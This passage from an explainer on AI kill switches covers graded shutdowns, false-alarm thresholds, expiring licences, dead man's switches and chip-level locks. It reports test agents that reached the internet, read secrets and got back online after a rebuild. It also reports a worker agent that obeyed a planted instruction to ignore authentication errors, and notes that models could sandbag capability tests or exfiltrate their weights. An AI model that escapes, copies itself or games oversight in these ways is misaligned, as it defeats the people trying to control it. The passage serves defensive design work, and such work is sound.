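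Banks may share this weakness. The credit-rating firm Moody's warned in August 2026 that an outage at one major AI provider could spread quickly across its customers, Eastern Eye reports. In Britain, a parliamentary committee found that financial regulators ran no AI-specific stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical suppliers by the end of 2026. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Without AI-specific stress tests, officials would have to guess C during an emergency.

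Ordinary computer failures show how far the effects of a shutdown can spread. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025) describes how a 15-hour failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted at least hundreds of companies. A year earlier, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had halted air travel and paralysed banks, even though its software was there to protect those computers, as a shutdown trigger would be.

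### Slow, isolate, pause, stop

An operator has options between doing nothing and cutting the power. According to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

If a stronger measure adds ΔC to the harm done by a false trip and prevents a further fraction Δr of the harm L, it is worth using over the weaker one when p exceeds ΔC/(ΔC + ΔrL). The table applies this with L = 100.

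| Measure | Effect on the system | Cost of a false trip | Harm prevented | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Takes fewer actions per minute | 0.01 | 20% | 0.05% |
| Isolate | Keeps running without outside connections | 0.1 | 60% | 0.2% |
| Pause | Stops computing but keeps its saved work | 1 | 90% | 3% |
| Stop | Loses its power supply, as does everything else on site | 20 | 95% | 79% |

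In the example of the thousand clusters, a single alarm was genuine 0.27 percent of the time. That justifies isolating the cluster but not pausing it. If two monitors that each catch 90 percent of losses both raise an alarm, the probability that control has been lost rises to about 69 percent, which justifies a pause but not a power cut. A power cut requires so much certainty because, in this example, it protects only slightly more than a pause does. If the operator thought the system could resist the pause, the pause would prevent less harm and the threshold for cutting the power would fall.

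Gruetzemacher would generally leave large-scale infrastructure shutdowns to people because of the risk of false positives. He allows a possible exception, with an extreme threshold, if the loss of control has left people unable to carry out containment themselves. He also recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, so that they need not return suddenly to full operation after a pause.

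The drawback of graded measures is that a mild one can warn a hostile system. An agent that notices it has been slowed down may rush to copy its weights before anyone isolates it. If a system might do this, the operator could skip the slowdown and isolate it at the first alarm.

Anthropic uses a mild measure against misuse. Since Fable 5's return, it has sent requests that its safety classifier blocks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. When the classifier blocks a harmless request, the user only gets a weaker answer, so C is small and a low threshold makes sense, though many users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad.

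A fallback reduces C only if it works when the main system stops. On 3 September 2026 Claude had a partial outage of almost three hours, and Grok, a rival AI service, also failed that day. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* says the failures may have been unrelated, or customers switching services may have added to the load. The fallback also shouldn't be another copy of the suspect model, which could have the same fault or goal. For essential services, the safest fallback may be simpler software or trained staff who can do the work slowly.

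### When staff turn the trigger off

Staff who deal with 365 false trips a year learn to expect another one. If they assume each alarm is false, they will be right 99.7 percent of the time, and they will get customers back online sooner by bypassing the trigger. Bypassing it during a real loss of control could be catastrophic, but most staff will never see one.

Mike Williams, chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon rig, testified in 2010 that the crew had kept the general alarm from sounding automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean defended the setting as normal practice.

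The threshold should account for the risk that false trips lead staff to disable the trigger. Suppose each false trip raises by k the chance that staff have disabled it when a real loss of control occurs. The full cost of a false trip is then C + kL. If C is 1, L is 10,000 and k is 0.001, a false trip costs 11 instead of 1, and the threshold rises from 0.01 percent to 0.11 percent. However large L is, the threshold never falls below k/(1 + k), which here is about 0.1 percent, so even someone who fears an enormous catastrophe has a reason not to fire at the faintest suspicion.

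A company can reduce k by making each bypass expire after an hour and reporting it to someone outside the team. It can also reward staff for fixing the causes of false trips, since a team with no other way to stop them will be tempted to turn off the trigger.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

A known threshold can also change how people behave as they approach it. On 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges began using a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if the main index of large companies moved 5 percent and ended trading for the day if it moved 7 percent. The market fell through both limits that afternoon. It did so again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the circuit breaker that night.

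Investors who saw the index approaching a limit had a reason to sell before they lost the chance, and their selling pushed it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The 5 percent pause probably strengthened it, because investors then knew that only 2 percentage points remained before the market closed. The corresponding limits in the United States are further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 percent. The circuit breaker doesn't explain the whole fall, because investors were already worried about China's economy and currency, and prices kept falling later in January without it.

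A trigger for AI could have a magnet effect even if the AI is harmless. Suppose a company announces that it will pause a shared cluster when outgoing traffic reaches a fixed limit. As traffic nears the limit, customers may rush to download their work, and the downloads could trip the trigger. The company could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each account, so that one customer's traffic can't stop another's work, and by guaranteeing that customers can retrieve their files during a pause.

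## How does a dead man's switch stop an AI when nobody gives an order?

An expiring permission runs out on schedule unless people renew it, so it doesn't have to measure anything before it acts, as a circuit breaker does. People can also argue about a circuit breaker's limit.

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) includes a switch inside each device that fires when a regular "All-OK" signal fails to arrive. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes making AI systems depend on digital tokens that soon expire, so whoever issues the tokens could shut the systems down by no longer issuing them. Petrie (2025) gives a practical reason for this approach in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a physically shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, but the chip's permission to run can still expire.

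### From signature to stop

People sign each renewal with a private key, which they keep off the device. The device holds the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. An agent that reads everything on the device therefore can't sign its own renewal. It could still get around the check by replacing the public key, so that key must be stored where the agent can't change it.

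In Petrie's design, which puts the check into the chip itself, a renewal has five steps:

1. The device generates a random number and sends it to the people who hold the private key.
2. If they want the system to keep running, they sign a licence for that number and send it back.
3. The device checks the signature and the number, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation the device performs reduces the allowance by one.
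5. When the allowance reaches zero, the device stops working.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so nobody gains time by restarting the device.

The random number prevents replay, in which someone records a genuine licence and presents it again. Yesterday's licence matches yesterday's number, so the device rejects it today. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that uses numbered licences instead. Each licence names a single device, which accepts only a number higher than any it has already used. Signers can issue these licences in advance, but that lets an owner stockpile them. Thirty unused one-day licences would keep a device running for a month after the signers stopped issuing them. The device also has to store the highest number it has used, and an attacker who can restore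 an old copy of its memory can use old licences again.

Petrie's example licence from 2024 allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is about 11.6 days at a billion cycles a second. If the device counts cycles or operations, an attacker can't extend the licence by setting the date back. However, if it counts only operations, an agent that computes sparingly could stretch one day's allowance over several weeks, so the device needs a clock to guarantee a stop by a certain hour.

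*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a dead man's switch in a system that supervises AI agents and their jobs on supercomputers. Each process runs on a lease, a temporary permission that lasted ten seconds in one of the tests. The process times the lease on a clock that only runs forwards, starting when it requests the lease rather than when the reply arrives, and subtracts a safety margin. It therefore always gives up the lease before it expires by the clocks of the computers that granted it.

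### What counts as stopped

When a lease lapses in Metere's system, a supervisor program pauses the process and lets it resume if a new lease arrives. If the machine's security device reports tampering, the supervisor kills the process. This division is sensible because most missed renewals will be accidents, and a pause keeps the work intact.

Stopping an agent must also stop whatever it has started. In an early version of the system, 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors had stopped. The later version pauses every process descended from the agent's program, looks again for new ones, and then kills them all. Programs can also check whether their lease is still valid before an irreversible step, which makes a pause less likely to interrupt them halfway through writing a file.

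*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a switch that lets agents' credentials lapse but leaves the agents running. A coordinating agent sends out a signed "heartbeat" every few seconds, and other services refuse any request that doesn't include a recent one. In one test, Deochake shut down the coordinator while five worker agents were busy. With ordinary login tokens that last an hour, the workers made 175 more tool calls over the next 45 seconds. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, a planted instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors. The worker obeyed and kept trying, but all ten attempts failed.

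Those workers could still compute and still had any data they had collected. That state may be good enough for an agent that books travel. An agent that might find another way to escape is safely stopped when it performs no computation, none of its credentials work, its weights and records are on disk for investigators, and it can't restart without new signatures.

### How often to renew

After the last valid renewal, a system can run for at most the renewal period plus any grace time the device allows for a late renewal. With daily renewal and six hours' grace, that is 30 hours. An agent can do a lot in much less time. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that 60 seconds is enough for about 6,000 unauthorised requests, or 100 a second. In a full day, an agent could also send out a one-terabyte file of weights at 12 megabytes a second, which a good office connection can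 manage.

Shorter periods cause more false trips, because each renewal is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails by accident and there is no grace time. With n renewals a year, the chance of at least one false trip is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If one renewal attempt in 10,000 fails, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 4 percent with daily renewal and about 58 percent with hourly renewal. If the system makes a second attempt that fails independently of the first, both fail only once in 100 million renewals. But some faults, such as a crashed signing server, block every attempt. The last column of the table assumes that one failure in ten is of this kind.

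| Renewal period | Longest run after the last renewal | Yearly chance of a false trip, no retry | With an independent retry | With a retry, if a tenth of failures block it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 7 days | 0.5% | 0.00005% | 0.05% |
| Day | 24 hours | 4% | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| Hour | 60 minutes | 58% | 0.009% | 8% |
| Minute | 60 seconds | Almost certain (about 53 a year) | 0.5% | 99% |

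Further retries barely change the last column, because a shared fault blocks them all. Sending each chip a message every minute, as Nitzberg suggests, would therefore need either very reliable equipment or a grace period.

Deochake's simulations have the same limitation, since they assumed that each heartbeat was lost independently. When the network lost 10 percent of heartbeats, services refused 0.15 percent of legitimate requests. Sending each heartbeat by two paths cut this to 0.01 percent, but the second path would not help if both ran through the same broken router.

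Renewing early is a better defence against shared faults. If a permission lasts 24 hours and people renew it every six, an outage can last almost 18 hours before anything stops, and the system still can't run for more than 24 hours after the last renewal. That limit holds only if each renewal resets the remaining time to 24 hours. Petrie's 2025 licences add to the remaining time instead, so frequent renewals could build up a reserve unless the signers add only a little time with each one.

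Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give owners time to restore communications by satellite or bring the licences in on a storage device. That period makes sense for limiting how long stolen chips stay useful, but it is far too long for stopping an agent that might be copying itself today.

### How many signatures?

If the switch relies on a single private key, anyone who steals the key or coerces its holder can keep the system running. Petrie's 2024 design could instead require signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of them. Requiring more signatures makes theft and coercion harder, but it also makes false shutdowns more common, because too many signers may be unavailable at once.

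| Signatures needed | Keys a thief needs | Signers who must refuse to stop the system | Chance of a false trip on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 23% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise, although a 0.12 percent daily chance of a false trip adds up to about one in three over a year. The bigger drawback is that one or two worried signers can't stop the system by refusing to sign. A company could also let any one signer order an immediate stop, but that would be a kill switch, which works only if the order reaches the device.

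In Metere's system the signers are computers. With two, both must agree, so a single crash eventually pauses all the work. With four, three must agree, so one can crash without pausing the work. With ten, seven must agree, so three can crash.

### Stolen keys, wrong clocks and tired signers

A thief with enough private keys can sign renewals indefinitely, however short the renewal period. The remedy is to tell every device to stop trusting those keys, but that requires contacting the devices, which expiring permissions were supposed to make unnecessary. Deochake concedes that heartbeats can't solve this problem offline. Losing the keys is also dangerous, because the devices would then stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, though each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

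An inaccurate clock can delay the shutdown. With the settings Deochake recommends, an agent's credentials should stop working within 40 seconds of the last heartbeat. If the clock on the server that checks them is 30 seconds behind, they can last up to 70 seconds. If the clock is ahead, the server refuses valid credentials, which is the safer error. Petrie suggests that a device compare several meters to detect deliberate tampering, and cancel its remaining allowance if their readings differ.

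Extra signers protect against a threat to one of them, but they do little against deception if all five read the same reassuring report, because it can mislead them all at once (a human common-cause failure).

Frequent signing also wears people out. Hourly renewal by three people takes 26,280 signatures a year. At five minutes each, that is 2,190 hours, or more than one full-time job. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), too many requests for approval lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants. The signers will probably either stop reading what they sign or have a script sign for them. A scripted renewal works like a watchdog timer, since it shows only that the script is running. Petrie expected that owners could automate most of the licensing work, which is reasonable if a regulator just wants to know who has the chips, but not if the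 signature is supposed to mean that somebody has checked on the AI.

If the switch trips by mistake, the quickest fix is to sign a very long permission or turn off enforcement. Metere's software has a trial mode in which the program that approves new jobs records its decisions but blocks nothing. A site that never left this mode would have no protection. Turning off enforcement should require at least as many signatures as a renewal.

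### When everybody keeps signing

An expiring permission helps when people know that something is wrong but can't reach the system or can't agree on what to do. It doesn't help when they think nothing is wrong, because they will keep renewing it. The pedal on the train at Waterfall failed in much the same way, because the driver's foot kept sending the "continue" signal.

If OpenAI had used daily renewals in 2026, about 50 would have needed a signature between the day the agents first accessed the internet and the day the company began stopping the tests. The signers would probably have approved nearly all of them, since staff let the tests continue even after an alert. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

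Deochake's heartbeats are even more exposed to this problem, because they come from the coordinating agent and not from a person. If that agent is out of control, it can keep sending them. Deochake acknowledges that the protocol "does not detect misalignment" and that someone else has to notice the trouble and shut the coordinator down.

Supporters of dead man's switches for AI have tended to like them mainly because the switches don't have to detect a threat. In one simple version, a mechanical timer cuts the power to a cluster of chips if nobody resets it within a week. The timer would run out only if the people with access were unable or unwilling to reset it. Supporters also think developers would accept such a switch fairly readily, since those who trust their systems don't expect it to fire. They concede that a superintelligent system could get around the switch, but they hope to catch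 its weaker predecessors, which can't yet hide all their deception.

Critics reply that the switch leaves the underlying problem unsolved and covers only the hardware it is attached to. Some add that anyone who could guarantee that a hostile AI would never copy itself elsewhere would already have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. This last argument goes too far, because a strict limit on outgoing data can keep a large file inside a building without making the AI any more trustworthy. Another worry is that a key holder could threaten to let the permission lapse unless the AI obeyed, which is a good reason not to give one person the only key.

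The weakest step in the supporters' case is the claim that a switch would catch an AI that can't hide its deception. A timer can't detect deception, so someone has to notice it and decide not to reset the timer. OpenAI's agents left plenty of evidence, but the company still took weeks to understand it.

### Asking for evidence of control

One reply to this objection is to require the signers to have positive evidence that people are still in control before they renew. A lack of information would then stop the system.

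*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that, roughly, limits what an agent may do according to the evidence that it is safe. Evidence counts only while it is valid and applies to present conditions. For example, tests might show that a trading agent is safe in calm markets. If the market turns turbulent, those tests no longer apply, and the agent may have to make smaller trades or only recommend them, even though nobody has changed the agent or found a fault in it. Queued orders also need fresh approval. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker and doesn't claim that it prevents harmful behaviour in general.

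Signers deciding whether to renew an agent's authority should give no weight to evidence that comes from the agent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, would let an agent's own evidence affect how much authority it has below a fixed ceiling, but never raise the ceiling. A renewal extends the agent's authority in time, so the rule for renewals should be at least as strict.

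Every lease in Metere's system already requires a signed report from the machine's security device that it has found no tampering. In twelve live attacks, including one in which two of the four coordinating computers colluded, the system stopped the work or refused the attacker. In another test, all 16 AI agents paused when too few coordinators were left to agree. Metere works for the company that makes the system and ran these tests on a single machine. The tests also concern the state of the hardware, and an untampered machine can run a badly behaved agent. Metere acknowledges that leases limit who may act but not what they compute.

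For a set of tests like OpenAI's, signers could ask for several things before each renewal:

- a traffic count, from equipment the agents can't reach, that shows no unapproved connections;
- attestation that the machines are running the software that reviewers examined;
- a report from someone outside the team who has read a random sample of the agents' records;
- proof that the monitor has caught a planted attack since the last renewal.

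The traffic count would have to cover OpenAI's software store, because the agents got online through it.

Planted attacks matter because a monitor that raises no alarm may just be bad at detecting attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives figures from Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each run had had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten runs. Daily checks with the same monitor may therefore catch very few attacks that the first check missed.

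If renewal required the monitor to catch an attack chosen at random from those 40, renewal would fail at least half the time. A company whose system stopped every other day would be tempted to plant easier attacks.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a limited version of a dead man's switch, because doubt is a reason to stop. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring that issues these alerts covers all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. But the 30 minutes start only when there is an alert, so the work continues by default until then.

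A company could also set an end date that nobody can postpone. It might stop every agent after a week, wipe the machines, and start again with new credentials. This would interrupt a loss of control even if nobody had noticed it. The interruption might not be permanent, as OpenAI found when agents got back online soon after it rebuilt its software store.

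## Can the off switch be built into the chip?

An expiring permission stops an AI only if something enforces it. An agent that controls a server can delete a check that runs there as ordinary software, so several researchers want to put the check in the AI chip or in the hardware around it. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, but that enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical".

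### Where a lock could sit

An AI chip does the arithmetic, but other parts of the server start it, feed it data and connect it to other servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers many of these parts as places for a lock. The last row of the table shows a later design by Petrie.

| Place | What it can observe | What it could stop | Main weakness |
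|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processor | Jobs and data on their way to the chip | Jobs that pass through it | Whoever controls the server can replace it |
| Firmware on the chip | Almost everything in the chip, including its memory | The whole chip | Needs the chipmaker's help |
| Server management module | Power draw, perhaps the chip's memory | The server's power supply | Sits off the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |
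| Network card | Traffic between servers, perhaps the chip's memory | Jobs that need many servers | A job on one server may not use it |
| Guard processor in a sealed case | Data and instructions entering or leaving the chip | The flow of data, or the chip itself | The case must resist tampering and still let heat out |
| Small circuits throughout the chip | Only the licence and a count of operations | The operations they perform | Works only in newly designed chips |

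Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device. Many chips have secure boot, so they start only if the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and an agent can't install its own version. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each chip for jobs like this, and some of them can access everything in the chip.

A lock that can stop a chip may not be able to detect what the chip is doing. The management module could cut a server's power, but it mostly measures power use. Attestation can supply some of this information. The server's main processor and the AI chip use keys in protected hardware to sign a record of the software and data loaded, which an auditor can check later. Petrie and Aarne point out that attestation doesn't stop the owner from running other software without a record. However, a regulator could require complete records before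 issuing the next licence, so a chip with gaps in its records would soon stop working.

### The operating licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed "secure, governable" chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips required a licence.

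*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that, when they expire, either shut the chip down or reduce its capacity. Reducing capacity makes a late renewal less disruptive, but it also lets an AI that has escaped oversight keep running at a slower speed.

These licences were mainly a response to theft and smuggling, and they are less suited to a loss of control. Each licence covers a whole chip, so withholding it stops everything running there, including other customers' work. The licensing body would know who owns each chip but not necessarily which AI is running on it, so in an emergency it would need the cloud provider to identify the right chips. An agent could move to other chips in the meantime.

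### A firmware update

Petrie's 2024 design put the licence check in firmware, so owners could install it on chips they already had. Nvidia's public documents suggested its H100 chip already had secure boot and protection against reinstalling old firmware. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that deployment could follow within a year, compared with two to four years for a lock in hardware. Sixteen months after the design was published, Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches.

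The design has to work with whatever memory the chip already has. The safest place to record used licences is a row of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore. Petrie thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Daily licences would need a different method, such as the random numbers in Petrie's later design.

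### Ten thousand small locks

An attacker has to defeat a firmware lock at only a few points. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of independent locks across the chip. Each performs a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. A single successful attack would not be enough, because the attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them.

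Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand locks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

However, identical locks can share a flaw, in which case 10,000 copies are no safer than one. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. The locks also add ways for a chip to fail by accident. If each of the 10,000 locks had a one-in-a-million chance per year of jamming shut, and one jammed lock were enough to spoil the chip's results, about 1 percent of chips would fail each year. A cluster of 100,000 chips would lose nearly three a day.

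### A guard beside the chip

A licence lock enforces one rule, which is to stop when the allowance runs out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lock that could enforce many rules. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a separate guard processor that all data must pass through. The guard processor would check each job against a rule and sign a statement if the job complied. It could also block jobs that break the rule, if the owner or a regulator has set it to do so.

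The signed statement can leave out commercial secrets. For example, it could confirm that a company used less than a certain amount of computation to train a model, without giving the exact figure. This matters most for agreements between countries that don't trust each other's inspectors.

Some possible rules bear directly on loss of control. The guard processor could halt a training run if the model scored above a limit on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the case, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. If an agent sent out its own weights, the file would then be useless unless the agent also had access to an approved device.

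Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the test of abilities is a weak point, because someone could train a model to do badly on it. The guard processor also can't determine how people or agents will use the results of a computation. For example, searching software for security holes looks the same whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. An agent that has escaped oversight might therefore break no rule if it sticks to approved kinds of work.

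The guard processor would need only about 0.5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip to recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 main computing units. The tamper-resistant case is a harder problem. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance, but those protect cryptographic processors, which give off much less heat than an AI chip.

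They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unlikely. In July 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave hardware-enabled mechanisms their lowest readiness rating in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, meaning that no functional prototype exists. This is slightly harsh, since Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, though a device that measures power use is still far from one that enforces rules.

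### Slowing the chip instead

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls that slow AI models down rather than stop them completely. The controls restrict parts of a chip's memory system while it is running. AI models slow down a lot because they depend heavily on fast memory, but many other programs on the same chip do not slow down much.

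The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. Their main workloads were two matrix multiplications, the operation that takes up most of a language model's running time. One represents the stage when the model processes a prompt, and the other the stage when it generates an answer piece by piece. The table shows how much speed each stage lost at the strongest setting, which cut the resource to one-eighth of normal or made the delay eight times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

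| Control | Speed lost when reading | Speed lost when writing | Flip-flops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the cache that all cores share | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay each request to that cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Limit how often that cache replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Limit simultaneous access to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% | None |

On a chip with tens of billions of transistors, 10,000 flip-flops use a negligible share of the circuitry. An 80 percent loss of speed means the work takes five times as long. No single control slows both the reading and writing stages this much, so slowing an agent that does a lot of both would take at least two controls.

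Ma and colleagues also estimated the effect on three complete models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B) by adding up the simulated times of their main operations, and found a similar pattern. Six other programs, from fields such as graphics and scientific computing, slowed far less, except for a scientific simulation that also relies on each core's own memory. By contrast, turning off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

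The controls switch in a single clock cycle, and in the reading test the chip took 5,000 to 80,000 cycles to settle at its new speed. Ma and colleagues convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds. Either time is short enough for a shutdown trigger.

They leave open what should activate the controls. The trigger could be a detector on the chip, which would require advances in understanding what a model is doing, or a signed message from a trusted authority. A message has the same weakness as any kill switch, because the chip keeps running at full speed if the message never arrives. One solution would be to throttle the chip when its operating licence expires.

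Slowing the chip gives people more time to investigate an agent that is thinking or writing code. It would do little against an agent that is already sending out its weights, because the speed of copying a file depends mainly on storage and the network. An agent could also make up the lost speed by using five times as many chips, if it had access to them.

### Getting around the lock

An AI can't physically tamper with a chip itself, so the danger comes mainly from thieves, governments and anyone the AI persuades to help it. Someone with access to a chip can sometimes get unsigned firmware past secure boot by disturbing the voltage at the right moment. Doing this to thousands of separate circuits at once is much harder, and the features on advanced chips are too small for most common circuit-editing tools. Petrie designed the 2025 locks to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock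 more than 10,000 chips. A developer that only wants to stop an AI running in the developer's own guarded building probably needs less protection.

Flawed firmware is a more ordinary risk. If a chipmaker signs a version with a security hole, attackers can keep exploiting the hole on any chip that still accepts that version. The chipmaker can also remove a lock by mistake. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit in some setups.

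The update channel may be an attacker's best target. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could produce firmware without the lock, and the chips would accept it. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve each update. But their guard processors might also block any chip that hasn't installed a new update in, say, three months. Under that rule, anyone able to withhold updates could shut down every chip that depends on them, and a malicious update could reach all of those chips within three months.

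A stolen licensing key is particularly hard to deal with in Petrie's 2025 design. The matching public key is part of the chip's wiring, which prevents anyone from replacing it with a false one but also means it can't be cancelled after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

An AI can use a network to attack keys and the servers that send updates, but not to attack a sealed chip. If one of the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July 2026 had been a licensing key, even a perfect lock on the chip would have been useless. The private keys should therefore be kept on dedicated, physically guarded devices with no connection to the systems the AI uses.

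### The chips already in use

Nearly all of the world's AI computing power probably lacks an operating-licence lock. Some chips have the features needed for a firmware version of the lock, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggested that governments could make the update compulsory, or that installing it could be a condition of keeping a warranty or getting easy approval for future chip purchases. Owners could prove by attestation that they had installed it.

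Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add hardware locks to all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for developing the most advanced AI. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, ending between mid-2030 and late 2034 if chipmakers started now.

The second stage depends on how fast chip sales grow. If every new chip has a lock and the world's total computing power grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years the share without locks is:

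1/gᵗ

This assumes that nobody scraps old chips. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that total computing power will grow tenfold in two years, which would leave 10 percent of it without locks by then. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, 16 percent would lack locks after two years. If it only doubles every two years, the share without locks would take more than six and a half years to fall to 10 percent.

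These percentages fall because the total grows while the number of old chips stays the same. Ten percent of a much larger total could still be enough to run many copies of an escaped model. Some countries could also keep making chips without locks. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state with its own chip factories could gradually leave an agreement this way.

### A gift to hackers?

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected building kill switches into chips. The company argued that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's processors also run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a hostile shutdown could kill people.

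The main precedent Nvidia cites is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government backdoor undermined people's confidence in the system. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* raised similar worries about academic and industry researchers' earlier plan for chip licences. Hackers might attack the switches, and repressive governments might use them to shut down projects they disliked.

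A democratic government could also misuse an off switch built into chips. If the United States controlled the licences, it could threaten to stop another country's data centres during a trade dispute. It already cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models at short notice in June 2026.

Even a rumour of a switch can cause trouble for a chipmaker. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied it. If customers responded to real locks by buying chips from countries that don't require them, the locks would cover less of the world's computing power.

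Supporters reply that a lock need not be secret. Petrie and colleagues want designs that anyone can inspect, and the chip's owner can load a licence onto it without any remote connection. This answers Nvidia's objection to controls that work without the user's knowledge. Nvidia's objection to controls that the user can't remove still stands, because a removable lock won't stop anyone who wants to keep the chip running.

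Another reply is to divide the keys among several countries. Petrie and colleagues would have several major states approve every rule, so that none could use the system for its own political ends. But no number of required signatures can fully protect against both coercion and recklessness. If renewal needs four signatures out of five, any two countries can shut down everyone's chips. If it needs only one, no country can shut down another's chips by itself, but a reckless country can keep its own running even if the other four object.

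The lock could also be made less powerful. According to Petrie and colleagues, guard processors that only verify claims would give states no coercive power they don't already have. Such processors also couldn't stop an AI, however. Throttling is a better compromise, because a mistaken or malicious signal would slow AI work without stopping most other programs. Petrie and colleagues also keep the part that responds to tampering separate from the guard processor, so that nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely. They still accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse".

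Nvidia's objections apply most strongly to a universal switch and much less strongly to a lock on one developer's own chips. An AI company could buy lockable chips for its largest cluster and share the keys with an outside body. Anyone who stole those keys could stop that cluster but not hospital scanners, and no government would gain power over another country's computers. This would cover cases where a developer loses control of an AI in its own data centre, and it wouldn't require every chipmaker to take part.

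### What Congress is considering

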